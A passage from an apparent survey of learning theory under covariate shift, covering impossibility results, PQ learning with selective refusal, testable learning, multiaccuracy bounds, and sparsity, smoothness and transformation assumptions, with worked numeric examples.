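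The proof uses two nested classes that both have VC dimension 1, so the result does not depend on a difference in complexity. Each class contains two classifiers that differ only on a short interval with source probability 1/(32m), and the learner must choose between them. With probability at least 7/8, neither the source sample nor the target sample contains an input from either class's interval. One interval has a small target probability, of order m^(−1/ρ) for a small ρ, so a wrong choice there adds little target error. The other has a larger ρ and a much larger target probability. A learner that knew this would choose from the class with the smaller target probability, but it cannot tell from these samples which class that is. With exponents 1 and 2 and m = 1,000,000 source examples, the two errors are of order one in a million and one in a thousand. In this case the proof covers up to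 176 target examples, and a learner with many more could tell the intervals apart.

### Learning from many sources

With a single source, as above, a learner can adapt to an unknown ρ. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows that this is not possible in general with many sources, even if the same classifier is best for all of them and for the target. A learner that knows which sources have the smallest exponents can pool their samples and ignore the rest. Without this knowledge, it may be unable to find the few good sources among many uninformative ones. Knowing how the sources rank by closeness to the target is enough to solve the problem. When label noise is low (β = 1), pooling all the samples is nearly optimal even without a ranking.

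The proof of that theorem works only when each source provides fewer than 2/β − 1 examples. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that larger samples do not make it possible to recognise the good sources either. In a simple case, the labels in one source lean slightly towards the right answer, and the labels in all the others are fair coin tosses. The lean is just large enough that a learner who knows which source is informative is wrong with probability at most 1 percent. If there are at least 10¹⁶ sources, a learner who does not know this is wrong with probability at least 14.6 percent, however many examples each source provides, because many of the other sources also seem to lean by chance.

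The main theorem rules out the best rate for β between 0 and 1, but it requires a number of sources that grows with the number of examples per source. For β = 1/2 and m examples per source, it requires m^m sources, which is ten billion for m = 10 and 10²⁰⁰ for m = 100. Hanneke and Xu leave open whether a learner could adapt with fewer sources. Other work avoids the problem by assuming more about how the tasks are related, for instance that they share a projection of the inputs, which reduces the number of target labels needed (see "Assumptions about structure that allow learning beyond the training inputs").

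## Learners that may refuse to predict

The impossibility theorems for covariate shift apply to learners that must label every target input. A learner that may decline to answer, as a radiologist can pass an unfamiliar kind of scan to a colleague, can limit its mistakes on any target distribution, provided that some classifier in H labels source and target correctly. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such guarantee for classes of finite VC dimension.

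### Two kinds of error

From m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs, the learner returns a classifier h and a set A of inputs that it accepts. It refuses to label the rest. If f is the true rule, two probabilities must be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- mistakes, the probability that a target input is in A and h labels it differently from f,
- refusals, the probability that a source input is not in A.

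Goldwasser and colleagues call this PQ learning, after P and Q, their letters for the two distributions. The second condition limits refusals on the source because no limit on target refusals can hold for every target. In the red-pixel example, a learner that cannot rule out the pixel-dependent rule should refuse every picture with a yellow pixel, even if every target picture has one. It must still label nearly all pictures with a red pixel, so it cannot refuse everything.

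When the source and target overlap, a learner that refuses few source inputs also refuses few target inputs. With a weight ratio of C, it refuses at most a fraction ε/C of the target inputs. For any pair of distributions, the fraction is at most ε plus their total variation distance. For the heights of clerks and rowers, this bound is 43.3 percent when ε is 5 percent.

### Refusing where classifiers disagree

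The learner of Goldwasser and colleagues, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Run ERM on the source examples to get h.
2. Among the classifiers in H that agree with h on every source example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most target inputs not yet refused.
3. If it disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the target sample, refuse every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

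Suppose each classifier gives label 1 below a cut-off and label 0 above it. The largest source input with label 1 is 48, the smallest with label 0 is 53, and ERM returns a classifier h with its cut-off at 50. Of 1,000 target inputs, 300 lie between 48 and 50 and 20 lie between 50 and 53. Let ε be 5 percent. A cut-off just above 48 also fits the source sample but disagrees with h on 300 target inputs, which is more than 5 percent, so the learner refuses inputs between 48 and 50. A cut-off just below 53 disagrees with h on only 20, which is less than 5 percent, so the learner stops. If the true cut-off is below 50, h makes no mistakes on accepted inputs. If it is above 50, h is wrong on at most 2 percent of the target sample.

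Thresholds are an easy case, because the learner could refuse to predict anywhere between 48 and 53 without looking at target data. With 212 source examples, 99 percent of samples leave a gap that has at most 5 percent probability under the source distribution.

Intervals show why the learner generally needs target inputs. Suppose all 10,000 source examples have label 0. The true interval could lie in any of the 10,001 gaps between neighbouring source inputs, counting the two ends, and the target could be concentrated in that gap. Without target inputs, the learner would have to refuse every gap. With 1,000 target inputs, it refuses only the gaps that contain more than 50 of them, of which there are at most 19. If the true interval lies in a gap the learner accepts, answering 0 there is wrong on at most 50 of the 1,000 target inputs. Even the 19 widest gaps together contain, on average, only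 1.4 percent of the source distribution.

The general proof has the same two parts. The true rule f agrees with h on all source examples, so f was a candidate in step 2. When the learner stops, h and f therefore disagree on at most a fraction ε of the target sample outside the refused region. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Together, h and fewer than 1/ε classifiers from H determine the refused region, so it is about as complex as a set from a class of VC dimension d/ε. The region contains none of the m source examples, so by the theory without shift, its source probability is at most of order d/(εm), up to a logarithmic factor.

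Raising ε allows more mistakes and reduces refusals. The two balance when both are of order √(d/m), so about d/ε² examples are enough to keep both near ε. With the constants Goldwasser and colleagues give, about 257 million examples of each kind keep mistakes below 5 percent and refusals below 2.5 percent when d = 1,000 and δ = 0.01.

### Why the rate is worse than without shift

Without shift, the realizable case takes on the order of d/ε examples. Importance weights explain the extra factor of 1/ε. A learner that is given the weights can refuse every input that is more than 1/ε times as common in the target as in the source. These inputs have a source probability of at most ε, which is low enough for the learner to refuse them. On the other inputs, target error is at most 1/ε times source error, as if C were ε, so the earlier sample size of d/(εC) becomes d/ε². Rejectron achieves this order,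 up to a logarithmic factor, without being given the weights.

No learner can do better in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with a construction that, for d = 10 and m = 2,000, looks like this. H contains the classifiers that give label 1 to exactly 10 inputs. The source is uniform over 16,000 inputs, the target is uniform over 400 of them, and the true rule gives label 1 to a random 10 of those 400. The source sample contains about 47 of the 400, so the learner must decide what to do with the other 353:

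- Refusing them means refusing 353 of 16,000 source inputs, or 2.2 percent.
- Labelling them 0 is wrong about 8.8 of the 400 target inputs on average, which is also 2.2 percent.
- Labelling them 1 is wrong about most of the target.

If the target were uniform over all 16,000 inputs, labelling unseen inputs 0 would give an error of only 0.055 percent. The learner may know both input distributions exactly, so more unlabelled target inputs would not help. In general, mistakes and refusals add up to at least a constant times √(d/m).

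Rejectron's guarantee also covers target inputs chosen by an adversary who knows h and the true rule. In this setting, the size of both samples must be of order d/ε². Goldwasser and colleagues tested such an attack on handwritten letters. The adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 barely altered copies of it to the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of 77 percent on this test set, but only 0.8 percent on one that mixed capital letters with the lower-case letters used in training. A simplified version of their method, which trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept both errors and refusals low on both test sets.

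Refusals can be harmful too. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when the people missing from the training data would receive most of the refusals, and recommend collecting more diverse data instead.

### Noise and computing time

The guarantee becomes much weaker if no classifier in H is perfect. Suppose ten inputs each have a source probability of 1 percent, and all source labels are 0. The target is uniform over these ten inputs, and one of them, chosen at random and unknown to the learner, has label 1 in the target. If H contains the classifiers that give label 1 to exactly one of the ten, then one classifier in H has no target error and a source error of only 1 percent. But each input on which the learner refuses to predict adds 1 percent to its refusals on the source. Each input on which it predicts adds at least 1 percent to its expected target error, because the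 input makes up 10 percent of the target and the prediction is wrong with probability at least one tenth. Target errors and source refusals therefore add up to at least 10 percent on average, however much data the learner has. In general, if the best classifier has an error of η in both distributions, the sum can be of order √η.

Rejectron also relies on ERM, which is computationally intractable for many simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that a weaker tool, reliable learning, is enough. A reliable learner makes almost no false positives and finds nearly as many positives as the best classifier in H with no false positives. Their algorithm divides the inputs by the label h gives them. Within each part, it uses reliable learning to find regions that contain target inputs but almost no source inputs, and refuses to predict there.

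An example with four points shows why the division is necessary. Let H be the halfspaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. The source consists of two opposite points, u and −u, and the target also contains v and −v. The learner must refuse v and −v, but no halfspace in H contains both without also containing u or −u. After the division, each part contains one source point and one new point, which a halfspace can separate.

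Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner can be turned into an efficient reliable learner. Both kinds of learning appear to be computationally easier than agnostic learning without shift and harder than realizable learning without shift. Parities, which label a string of bits by whether a certain subset of them contains an odd number of ones, are easy to learn with refusals. The learner accepts an input if it is a sum (modulo 2) of source inputs, because their labels then determine its label. Agnostic learning of parities is believed to be hard. Conjunctions such as "fever and cough" are easy to learn without shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also give an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

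### Refusing the whole task

A hospital that wants to know whether it can use a classifier at all needs only one answer. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that either reject the whole task or accept it and return a classifier for every target input. The learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε.
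- Completeness: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every target distribution. Completeness is a weak requirement, because it lets the learner reject even slight, harmless shifts. In the agnostic case, soundness allows target error of up to a constant times λ, plus ε. Some dependence on λ is unavoidable, because reversing all the target labels would not change the learner's input.

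If only the number of examples matters, the bounds based on divergence already provide a learner that may refuse to predict. It runs ERM on the source, estimates the HΔH-divergence from unlabelled inputs, and accepts if the estimate is small. For halfspaces in k dimensions, this takes only on the order of k/ε² examples, up to a logarithmic factor. But all known algorithms for computing the divergence take time exponential in k. Klivans and colleagues therefore look for tests that are faster to compute, and to get them they assume that the source distribution is known and simple.

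### Certifying halfspaces by matching moments

Suppose the source is a standard Gaussian, in which the k features follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A moment of degree ℓ is the average of a product of ℓ features, with repetition allowed. For example, the average of x₁x₂ is a moment of degree 2. The learner estimates the target's moments from unlabelled inputs and rejects if any of them differs too much from the corresponding known moment of the source.

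To see what such a test can certify, suppose the true halfspace gives label 0 only to inputs more than five standard deviations from the centre in one particular direction. Only about 3 in 10 million source inputs lie there, so a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly contain only label 1 and give no information about the direction. If all the target inputs lay in that region, always answering 1 would be wrong on every one. But if the target's moments of degree 2 match the source's, the average squared distance from the centre is 1 in every direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/25 of the target inputs then lie in the region, so always answering 1 has a target error of at most 4 percent. Matching moments of degree 4 as well lowers the limit to 3/5⁴, or about 0.5 percent.

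Matching higher moments takes more computation. With 100 features, there are about 5,000 moments up to degree 2 and 4.6 million up to degree 4. For halfspaces this one-sided, Klivans and colleagues need to match moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε). For less one-sided halfspaces, the source examples determine the boundary precisely, so the learner only has to check that few target inputs fall where the boundary's position is still uncertain.

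The same idea works for other classes and for noisy labels. Write the labels as −1 and 1, and suppose that for every f in H there are polynomials q and q′ of degree ℓ with q ≤ f ≤ q′ everywhere and a small average of (q′ − q)² over the source. The learner fits a polynomial p of degree ℓ to the source labels by least squares and predicts the sign of p. If this sign is wrong at some input, p and f differ by at least 1 there. With E_T for an average over the target, and f perfect on both distributions,

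target error ≤ E_T[(p − f)²] ≤ 2 E_T[(p − q)²] + 2 E_T[(q′ − q)²].

Both terms on the right are averages of polynomials of degree at most 2ℓ, so the moments up to that degree determine them. If these moments match those of the source, both averages are about as small as they are there. The argument uses squares because the square of a polynomial is a polynomial, while its absolute value may not be. For halfspaces, the required degree is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

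### Removing the training error from the bound

The standard bound on target error adds the source error of h, a divergence term and λ. For a learner that minimises source error, the first term is the smallest source error in H, which λ also contains. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows that a different training objective removes the first term. The classifier h may be randomised, meaning that it can toss coins to choose a label. Its shift multiaccuracy error is

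SM(h) = the largest value of T(h ≠ f) − (source error of f) over all f in H.

SM(h) is small if h disagrees with each f in H on the target about as rarely as f errs on the source, or more rarely. Labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate it. Now let g be the classifier in H that achieves the joint error λ. As in the standard proof,

target error of h ≤ target error of g + T(h ≠ g) ≤ target error of g + source error of g + SM(h) = λ + SM(h).

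To control SM(h), let M(h) be the same quantity with the source in place of the target, so that S(h ≠ f) is at most M(h) plus the source error of f. Let disc(h) be the largest value of T(h ≠ f) − S(h ≠ f), a discrepancy in which one of the two classifiers is fixed as h. Then SM(h) is at most M(h) + disc(h), and therefore

target error of h ≤ M(h) + disc(h) + λ.

An algorithm from fairness research makes M(h) as small as desired by calling an agnostic learner repeatedly, leaving only disc(h) and λ.

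A classifier with a better guarantee can still have a higher error. In the earlier example with identical distributions and 20 percent random label noise, the best classifier has an error of 20 percent and a standard bound of 60 percent. If H also contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, a randomised classifier that gives the opposite of the best classifier's label 20 percent of the time has M(h) = 0 and a bound of only 40 percent, but its actual error is 32 percent. Matching the noise gives a better guarantee because the bound has to hold for every possible labelling of the target. If the target labels were all the opposite of what the best classifier predicts, λ would be 80 percent. The best source classifier would then be wrong about every target input, while the randomised one would have an error of exactly 80 percent.

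Stavropoulos also uses SM(h) to redefine soundness for agnostic learners that may reject the task. A learner that accepts must return a classifier with SM(h) ≤ ε, so its target error is at most λ + ε. An earlier definition allowed an additional term for the smallest source error in H. Without shift, it permitted up to three times the best error in H, which was too weak to imply ordinary agnostic learning. A learner that meets the new requirement can be converted into an agnostic learner, so known lower bounds for agnostic learning also apply to it.

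### How many examples the new definition requires

For a known distribution of source inputs, Stavropoulos characterises the sample size by the Rademacher complexity R of H, which measures how well the class can fit random signs on m source inputs:

- If R is at most ε, a number of examples of order m, times a power of 1/ε and log(1/δ), is enough for an accuracy of order ε.
- If R is larger than a certain constant times ε, every learner needs on the order of √m examples.

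The second statement assumes that m is at least of order 1/ε² and that H contains the constant classifiers and the opposite of each of its classifiers. It holds even if some classifier in H labels the source perfectly.

For a class of VC dimension d, R is at most of order √(d/m), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for fixed ε. The lower bound has a square root for the same reason as in the newspaper example. Suppose H contains every labelling of 10¹² equally likely inputs. R stays large until m is comparable to 10¹², so the lower bound is on the order of the square root of that number, or a million examples. A learner that may reject must be able to tell whether the target is concentrated on half of these inputs, and it can detect this only from repeated inputs.

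Checking for shift can therefore take many more examples than learning. In 2023, Klivans and colleagues found an extreme case in monotone functions of k bits, which never change from 1 to 0 when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Without shift, a learner can learn these functions under a uniform source in time 2^(√k), ignoring lower-order factors in the exponent. A learner that may reject the task needs at least 2^(0.04k) source or target examples for large k, even if a monotone function labels both distributions perfectly. The same lower bound holds for convex sets under a Gaussian source.

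### Time bounds for halfspaces

Most lower bounds on computing time in this area apply to statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm queries the average of a function over the source or target and receives the answer with a small error. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent and moment matching can both work this way.

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proved the first lower bounds of this kind for learners that may reject the task. Its target distributions are Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, where they match the low moments of a Gaussian but have noticeable probability far from the centre. A learner for general halfspaces must detect this, since the true halfspace might give these distant inputs a label that is almost absent from the source. A statistical query algorithm has to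 compare many high moments to detect it.

The new lower bound for the agnostic case comes from Stavropoulos. A learner with SM(h) ≤ ε can be converted into an agnostic learner with an excess error of order √ε. Agnostic learning of halfspaces with excess error ε takes time k^(1/ε²), up to constants in the exponent, and replacing ε by √ε gives k^(1/ε). The results for a Gaussian source in k dimensions are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents:

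| Task | Time that is enough | Time that statistical query algorithms need |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary through the centre, target error of order λ + ε | polynomial in k and 1/ε | |
| Any boundary, some halfspace perfect on source and target | k^(log 1/ε) | k^(log 1/ε) |
| Any boundary, agnostic, SM(h) ≤ ε | k^(1/ε²) | k^(1/ε) |
| Any boundary, agnostic, no shift | k^(1/ε²) | k^(1/ε²) |

The lower bounds hold only for certain ranges of k and ε. In the second row, for instance, k cannot be too large compared with 1/ε. The 2024 paper by Klivans and colleagues also shows that a single halfspace has no polynomial-time statistical query learner unless each label has probability at least ε under the source distribution. If this condition is met, even an intersection of several halfspaces is learnable in polynomial time, as long as their number is fixed and all their boundaries pass through the centre.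 For two halfspaces with arbitrary boundaries, the lower bound of k^(log 1/ε) still holds.

### The two kinds of refusal are equivalent

A learner that refuses single inputs can easily be turned into one that rejects whole tasks, by having it reject a task when it would refuse more than a few percent of a fresh target sample. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the opposite conversion is also possible, with only a polynomial increase in examples and computing time, if the original learner works for every source distribution. This direction seems harder because rejecting a whole task does not show which inputs are the problem.

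When a learner rejects a task, its decision contains information about the difference between source and target. Suppose it examines 1,000 inputs and accepts with probability 99 percent when they come from the source, but 50 percent when they come from the target. If the source inputs are replaced by target inputs one at a time, the acceptance probability falls by 49 percentage points over 1,000 steps, so at least one step lowers it by 0.049 percentage points or more. With suitable values for the other 999 inputs, the learner therefore becomes a test that can tell whether a single input came from the source or the target slightly better than chance.

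The conversion uses many such weak tests to split the inputs into regions, running the original learner again on each region. It stops splitting a region in any of three cases:

- The learner accepts the region, and its classifier labels the inputs there.
- The region has almost no source probability compared with its target probability, and the new learner refuses all inputs there.
- The region has almost no target probability compared with its source probability, so any label will do.

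Standard boosting methods, which combine weak tests by reweighting the examples, would not work here because the learner may accept a reweighted task and still produce a classifier that performs poorly on the real target.

Together with Kalai and Kanade's result, the equivalence shows that rejecting whole tasks is as hard as reliable learning when the source is arbitrary. A polynomial-time learner for halfspaces that worked for every source would also solve the open problem about DNF formulas, even if it only had to work when all inputs were some distance from the halfspace's boundary. This is why the fast algorithms above assume a Gaussian or similarly simple source.

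Klivans and colleagues also show that a learner can avoid this obstacle if it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the target. Their polynomial-time algorithm uses such queries to learn halfspaces for any source and any target, and it refuses to predict only on individual inputs, not on the target as a whole.

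## Assumptions about structure that allow learning beyond the training inputs

A learner can avoid most mistakes on unfamiliar inputs by refusing to classify them. To classify them accurately, it needs an assumption that connects their labels to the labels of its training examples. Aaronson and colleagues assume that the true rule depends on only a few features of the input. The other features can then change in any way without affecting the labels.

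### Rules that depend on few features

Suppose a clinic records N measurements for each patient, and a disease depends on only k of them. A classifier is k-sparse if it uses at most k features. Let f be the true rule, h a k-sparse classifier that fits all the source examples, and A the set of features, at most 2k in total, that f or h uses. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available to the learner for a fixed set of k features.

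Aaronson and colleagues prove that if the features in A have the same joint distribution in source and target, then h has a target error of at most ε with a number of source examples of order

(d + k log N)/ε,

up to a logarithmic factor. The learner needs no target data and does not have to know which features f uses. The features outside A may take values in the target that they never took in the source, so the weight ratio can be zero and the HΔH-divergence can be at its maximum.

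The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. These have the same joint distribution in source and target, so

target error of h = T(h ≠ f) = S(h ≠ f) = source error of h.

The theory without shift bounds the source error, using the VC dimension of the class of all k-sparse classifiers.

That class is a union of M smaller classes, one for each choice of k features, and M is at most N^k. If the union shatters D inputs, it produces all 2^D labellings of them, so at least one of the smaller classes produces 2^D/M or more. By Sauer's lemma, a class of dimension d produces only about D^d labellings. D therefore cannot be much larger than d + log M. The paper's explicit bound is 4d + 10k ln N, where the second term arises from not knowing which features matter.

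For k = 5 and N = 10,000, there are about 8 · 10¹⁷ ways to choose the features, but k ln N is only 46. If the rules are halfspaces on the chosen features, d is 6, and the explicit bound on the VC dimension of the union is 484. Solving the inequality between 2^D/M and Sauer's limit exactly lowers this bound to 88.

The effect on sample size is clearer if one counts labellings directly, as the classical proof does. ERM then succeeds if

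m ≥ (2/ε)(log₂(2/δ) + log₂ M + d log₂(2em/d)).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives:

| Halfspaces that use | VC dimension | Sufficient m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 known features | 6 | 3,050 |
| any 5 of 10,000 features | at most 88 | 5,650 |
| all 10,000 features | 10,001 | 4.5 million |

Searching for the five features takes about 2,600 extra examples. Without sparsity, the lower bound for shattered sets is 25,000 examples. These numbers don't include computing time, which would be enormous for a learner that tried every set of five features. Aaronson and colleagues leave efficient algorithms as an open problem.

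If the distributions of the features in A differ somewhat, the weight-ratio argument still works with the ratio calculated on A alone. This ratio can be much larger than the one for whole inputs. For example, if ten independent measurements each shift by one standard deviation, the restricted weight ratio for an accuracy of 5 percent, C(0.05), is about 0.000015 for all ten together but 0.08 for any one of them.

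### Why agreement on the true features is not enough

The condition covers the features that h uses as well as those that f uses. The photographs with a red pixel show why. Let x₁ be 0 or 1 depending on the animal, and let x₂ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The true rule is f = x₁, but x₂ is 0 in every source example, so a rule that predicts x₁ when x₂ is 0 and 1 − x₁ when x₂ is 1 also fits them all. If x₂ is 1 throughout the target, that rule is always wrong, even though x₁ has the same distribution in the source and the target.

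A learner restricted to k = 1 avoids this mistake, because the wrong classifier uses two features. This restriction is a precise form of Occam's razor, and Aaronson and colleagues apply it to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call an object "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far supports both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". But the "grue" rule depends on the date as well as the color, so a learner that prefers sparse rules chooses "green".

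Choosing the smallest k does not remove every wrong rule. Suppose a third feature x₃ indicates a mark that one camera prints on its photographs, and x₃ equals x₁ in every source example. The classifier h = x₃ is as sparse as the truth, but it is always wrong if x₃ is the opposite of x₁ in the target. If half the pictures in both source and target have x₁ = 1, each feature separately has the same distribution in the two, so comparing features one at a time would not reveal that the joint distribution of x₁ and x₃ has changed.

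The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. If we replace x₁ with a feature z that equals x₁ when x₂ is 0 and the opposite of x₁ when x₂ is 1, the true rule depends on both z and x₂, while the wrong rule depends only on z. A learner with k = 1 therefore picks the wrong rule. Goodman raised the same objection using the example of people for whom "grue" is a basic concept.

### Rules that depend on a few directions

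Rotating the axes can destroy sparsity, because a rule that depended on one feature may then depend on all of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, which are classifiers of the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix that turns the N features into k weighted sums. The proof is the same, except that A is now the subspace spanned by the rows of the matrices for f and h, and source and target must agree on the projection of the inputs onto A. Rotations no longer affect the guarantee, but recodings such as z still can, because z is not a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂.

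Learning takes more examples here, because there are infinitely many matrices to choose from. Even if g is fixed, the class can have infinite VC dimension. For example, let g be a square wave that outputs 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd, and take the points 2, 4, 8 and so on. Multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by the i-th point moves the number's binary digits i places to the left, so its i-th digit decides that point's label. For any labelling, there is therefore a multiplier that produces it.

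The dimension is finite if g combines a fixed number t of polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ. The paper's bound is then

2(kN + t · "k + ℓ choose ℓ") log₂(12t(ℓ + 1)).

For one quadratic inequality with k = 5 and N = 10,000, the bound is about 517,000, compared with about 50 million for quadratic inequalities in all the features. The first bound grows in proportion to N rather than log N. Slower growth is impossible in general, because halfspaces through the origin depend on a single direction and have VC dimension N.

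### Noise, and an experiment on incomes

In the agnostic case, the earlier bound of (opt + λ)/C + ε still holds, with C calculated only on the features that h and g use, where g is the sparse classifier with the smallest joint error. If source and target agree on those features, C is 1 and

target error of h ≤ opt + λ + ε,

where opt is the smallest source error of any k-sparse classifier. The sample size is of order (d + k log N + log(1/δ))/ε², and the same bound holds for subspace juntas with their own VC dimension. Choosing k involves a compromise. A small k can make opt and λ large, while a large k requires more examples and lets h use more features that may change.

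Aaronson and colleagues looked for this compromise in US census data from 2024. They trained logistic regression on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on Texans. After they restricted the data to the 30 most common occupations, there were 81,451 people from California and 58,797 from Texas. The model could use 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the standard feature set for this task. A penalty on the size of the coefficients set many of them to zero, and weaker penalties let the model use more columns. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, over five random splits of the Californian data:

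| Columns used (average) | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns. Around the same point, the model began to use columns whose distributions differed more between the states. Someone who chose the penalty by accuracy on new Californians would have used 449 columns and lost about half a percentage point of accuracy in Texas.

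The experiment is only weak evidence for the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues note that they compared columns one at a time and did not know which features the true rule uses, so they could not verify the condition on A. Most of the loss came between 604 and 702 columns, where the model gained few columns but the penalty became a thousand times weaker. Larger coefficients may explain that loss better than the number of columns does.

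### Labels that rarely change between nearby inputs

Another assumption is that nearby inputs usually have the same label. The strict form requires inputs with different labels to be at least some fixed distance apart. Ben-David calls this "unrealistically optimistic" for natural tasks. Urner uses a weaker version called probabilistic Lipschitzness. When each input has a fixed label, the probability that an input lies within distance t of a differently labelled one is at most φ(t), a function that shrinks to zero as t does.

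If inputs are uniform in a cube and the boundary between the labels is flat, φ(t) is proportional to t. If few inputs lie near the boundary, φ(t) falls faster as t approaches 0. The condition thus expresses the common idea that data form clusters, each with mostly one label, with boundaries in the sparse regions between them.

This assumption makes learning possible on the alternating points from the impossibility theorem. Under f₀ all labels are 0, so φ(t) is zero. Under f₁ every target input is very close to a source input with the opposite label, so φ(t) is 1 even for tiny distances. The assumption rules out f₁, so a learner that gives each target input the label of its nearest source example is right everywhere.

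A simple argument shows how many examples this learner needs when labels are fixed and inputs have N features between 0 and 1. Divide the cube into about (√N/t)^N boxes, as in Urner's filter for continuous inputs, so that any two inputs in the same box are at most t apart. If a target input's box contains a source example, its nearest neighbour is at most t away, and the label is wrong with probability at most φ(t). A box b contains no source example with probability (1 − S(b))^m. If S(b) is at least C·T(b) for every box, summing over the boxes gives

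expected target error ≤ φ(t) + (√N/t)^N/(eCm).

C is now a weight ratio for boxes only, so it can be positive even when source and target share no inputs. Suppose differently labelled inputs are more than 0.1 apart, so φ(0.1) = 0, and let C = 1/2. For an expected error of 5 percent, about 2,900 source examples are enough with two features, but with ten features the bound requires about 1.5 · 10¹⁶.

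Ben-David gives a bound that also covers noisy labels:

expected target error ≤ 2 · (smallest possible target error) + φ(t) + (4√N/(Ct)) · m^(−1/(N+1)).

Halving the last term takes 2^(N+1) times as many examples, which is 8 times as many for two features, 2,048 for ten and 2.1 million for twenty. Neither bound includes a VC dimension, because the learner does not choose from a class H. The number of features limits the learner instead.

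Smoother functions can be learned at faster rates. Kpotufe and Martinet showed in 2021 that a nearest-neighbour method is optimal under limited smoothness, according to *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025). The 2025 paper fits local polynomials, which take advantage of higher-order smoothness. However, *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that, for estimating an average over the target, no number of bounded derivatives makes up for a source that covers the target's outlying regions too thinly.

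### Shifts that a known transformation produces

Sometimes the user knows how the target may differ from the source, for example that photographs may be rotated, cropped or darker. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, describe such shifts by a collection 𝒯 of transformations of the input. Each transformation turns the source into a possible target by changing the inputs and keeping their labels. The goal is a classifier whose largest error over all these targets is small.

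The learner can apply every transformation in 𝒯 to its labelled examples and choose the classifier in H with the smallest worst-case training error. For the photographs, 𝒯 could contain "change nothing" and "make the top-left pixel yellow". The rule that depends on the pixel is wrong on every recoloured picture, so the learner rejects it without using any target inputs.

Let d_𝒯 be the VC dimension of the composed class, which contains every classifier that first transforms the input and then applies a member of H. Montasser and colleagues prove that a number of source examples of order

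(d_𝒯 + log(1/δ))/ε²

brings the worst-case error within ε of the smallest that any classifier in H achieves. The proof applies the ordinary agnostic theory to the composed class, so that training errors are close to true errors for all classifiers and all transformations at once.

How much larger d_𝒯 is than d depends on the transformations:

- For a finite collection, d_𝒯 is at most of order d + log |𝒯|. With d = 1,000, a thousand transformations add only about 7 to the expression in this bound.
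- For linear transformations, d_𝒯 is no larger than d if the classifiers in H begin with an arbitrary linear map. A halfspace applied to a linearly transformed input, for instance, is again a halfspace in the original input.
- In the worst case, d_𝒯 can be arbitrarily large when d is 1. Montasser and colleagues construct such classes and show that every proper learner for them needs a number of examples proportional to d_𝒯. They leave open whether a learner that may return classifiers outside H could do better.

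A low d_𝒯 guarantees little if the smallest worst-case error is high. Suppose H consists of the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and 𝒯 includes the map from x to −x. Each halfspace gives x and −x opposite labels (apart from points on the boundary), so its errors with and without this map add up to 100 percent. Every classifier in H therefore has a worst-case error of at least 50 percent, even though d_𝒯 is no larger than d.

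When the user is unsure which transformations matter, the learner can instead look for a classifier with low error on as many of them as possible. In an example from the paper, one classifier has errors of 1, 1 and 49 percent on three transformed distributions, and another has 49 percent on all three. The two are equally good if the goal is to minimise the largest error, but the first is better under the alternative rule because it has low error on two of the distributions. If some classifier in H has error at most ε/3 on k transformations, then with on the order of d_𝒯/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, the learner can find a classifier with error at most 3ε on at least k transformations.

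Adding transformed copies to the training data and running ERM, a common practice, is enough when some classifier in H is correct under every transformation. Otherwise it minimises the average error over transformations, and the largest error can remain high. For finite collections of transformations, Montasser and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly runs ERM and increases the weight of the transformations on which the current classifier does badly. They also trained networks on parities of random bits, but rearranging uniformly random bits does not change their distribution, so that experiment did not test performance under shift.

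### An unknown projection shared by source and target

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that source and target look alike after some projection of the inputs, but that the learner does not know which one. It has a class of candidate feature maps, such as all choices of k out of N features. At least one candidate must meet three conditions:

- It keeps the information needed to classify the source as well as possible, with a gap between inputs of different classes.
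- It places every target input close to some source input.
- Source and target inputs that it places close together have the same best label.

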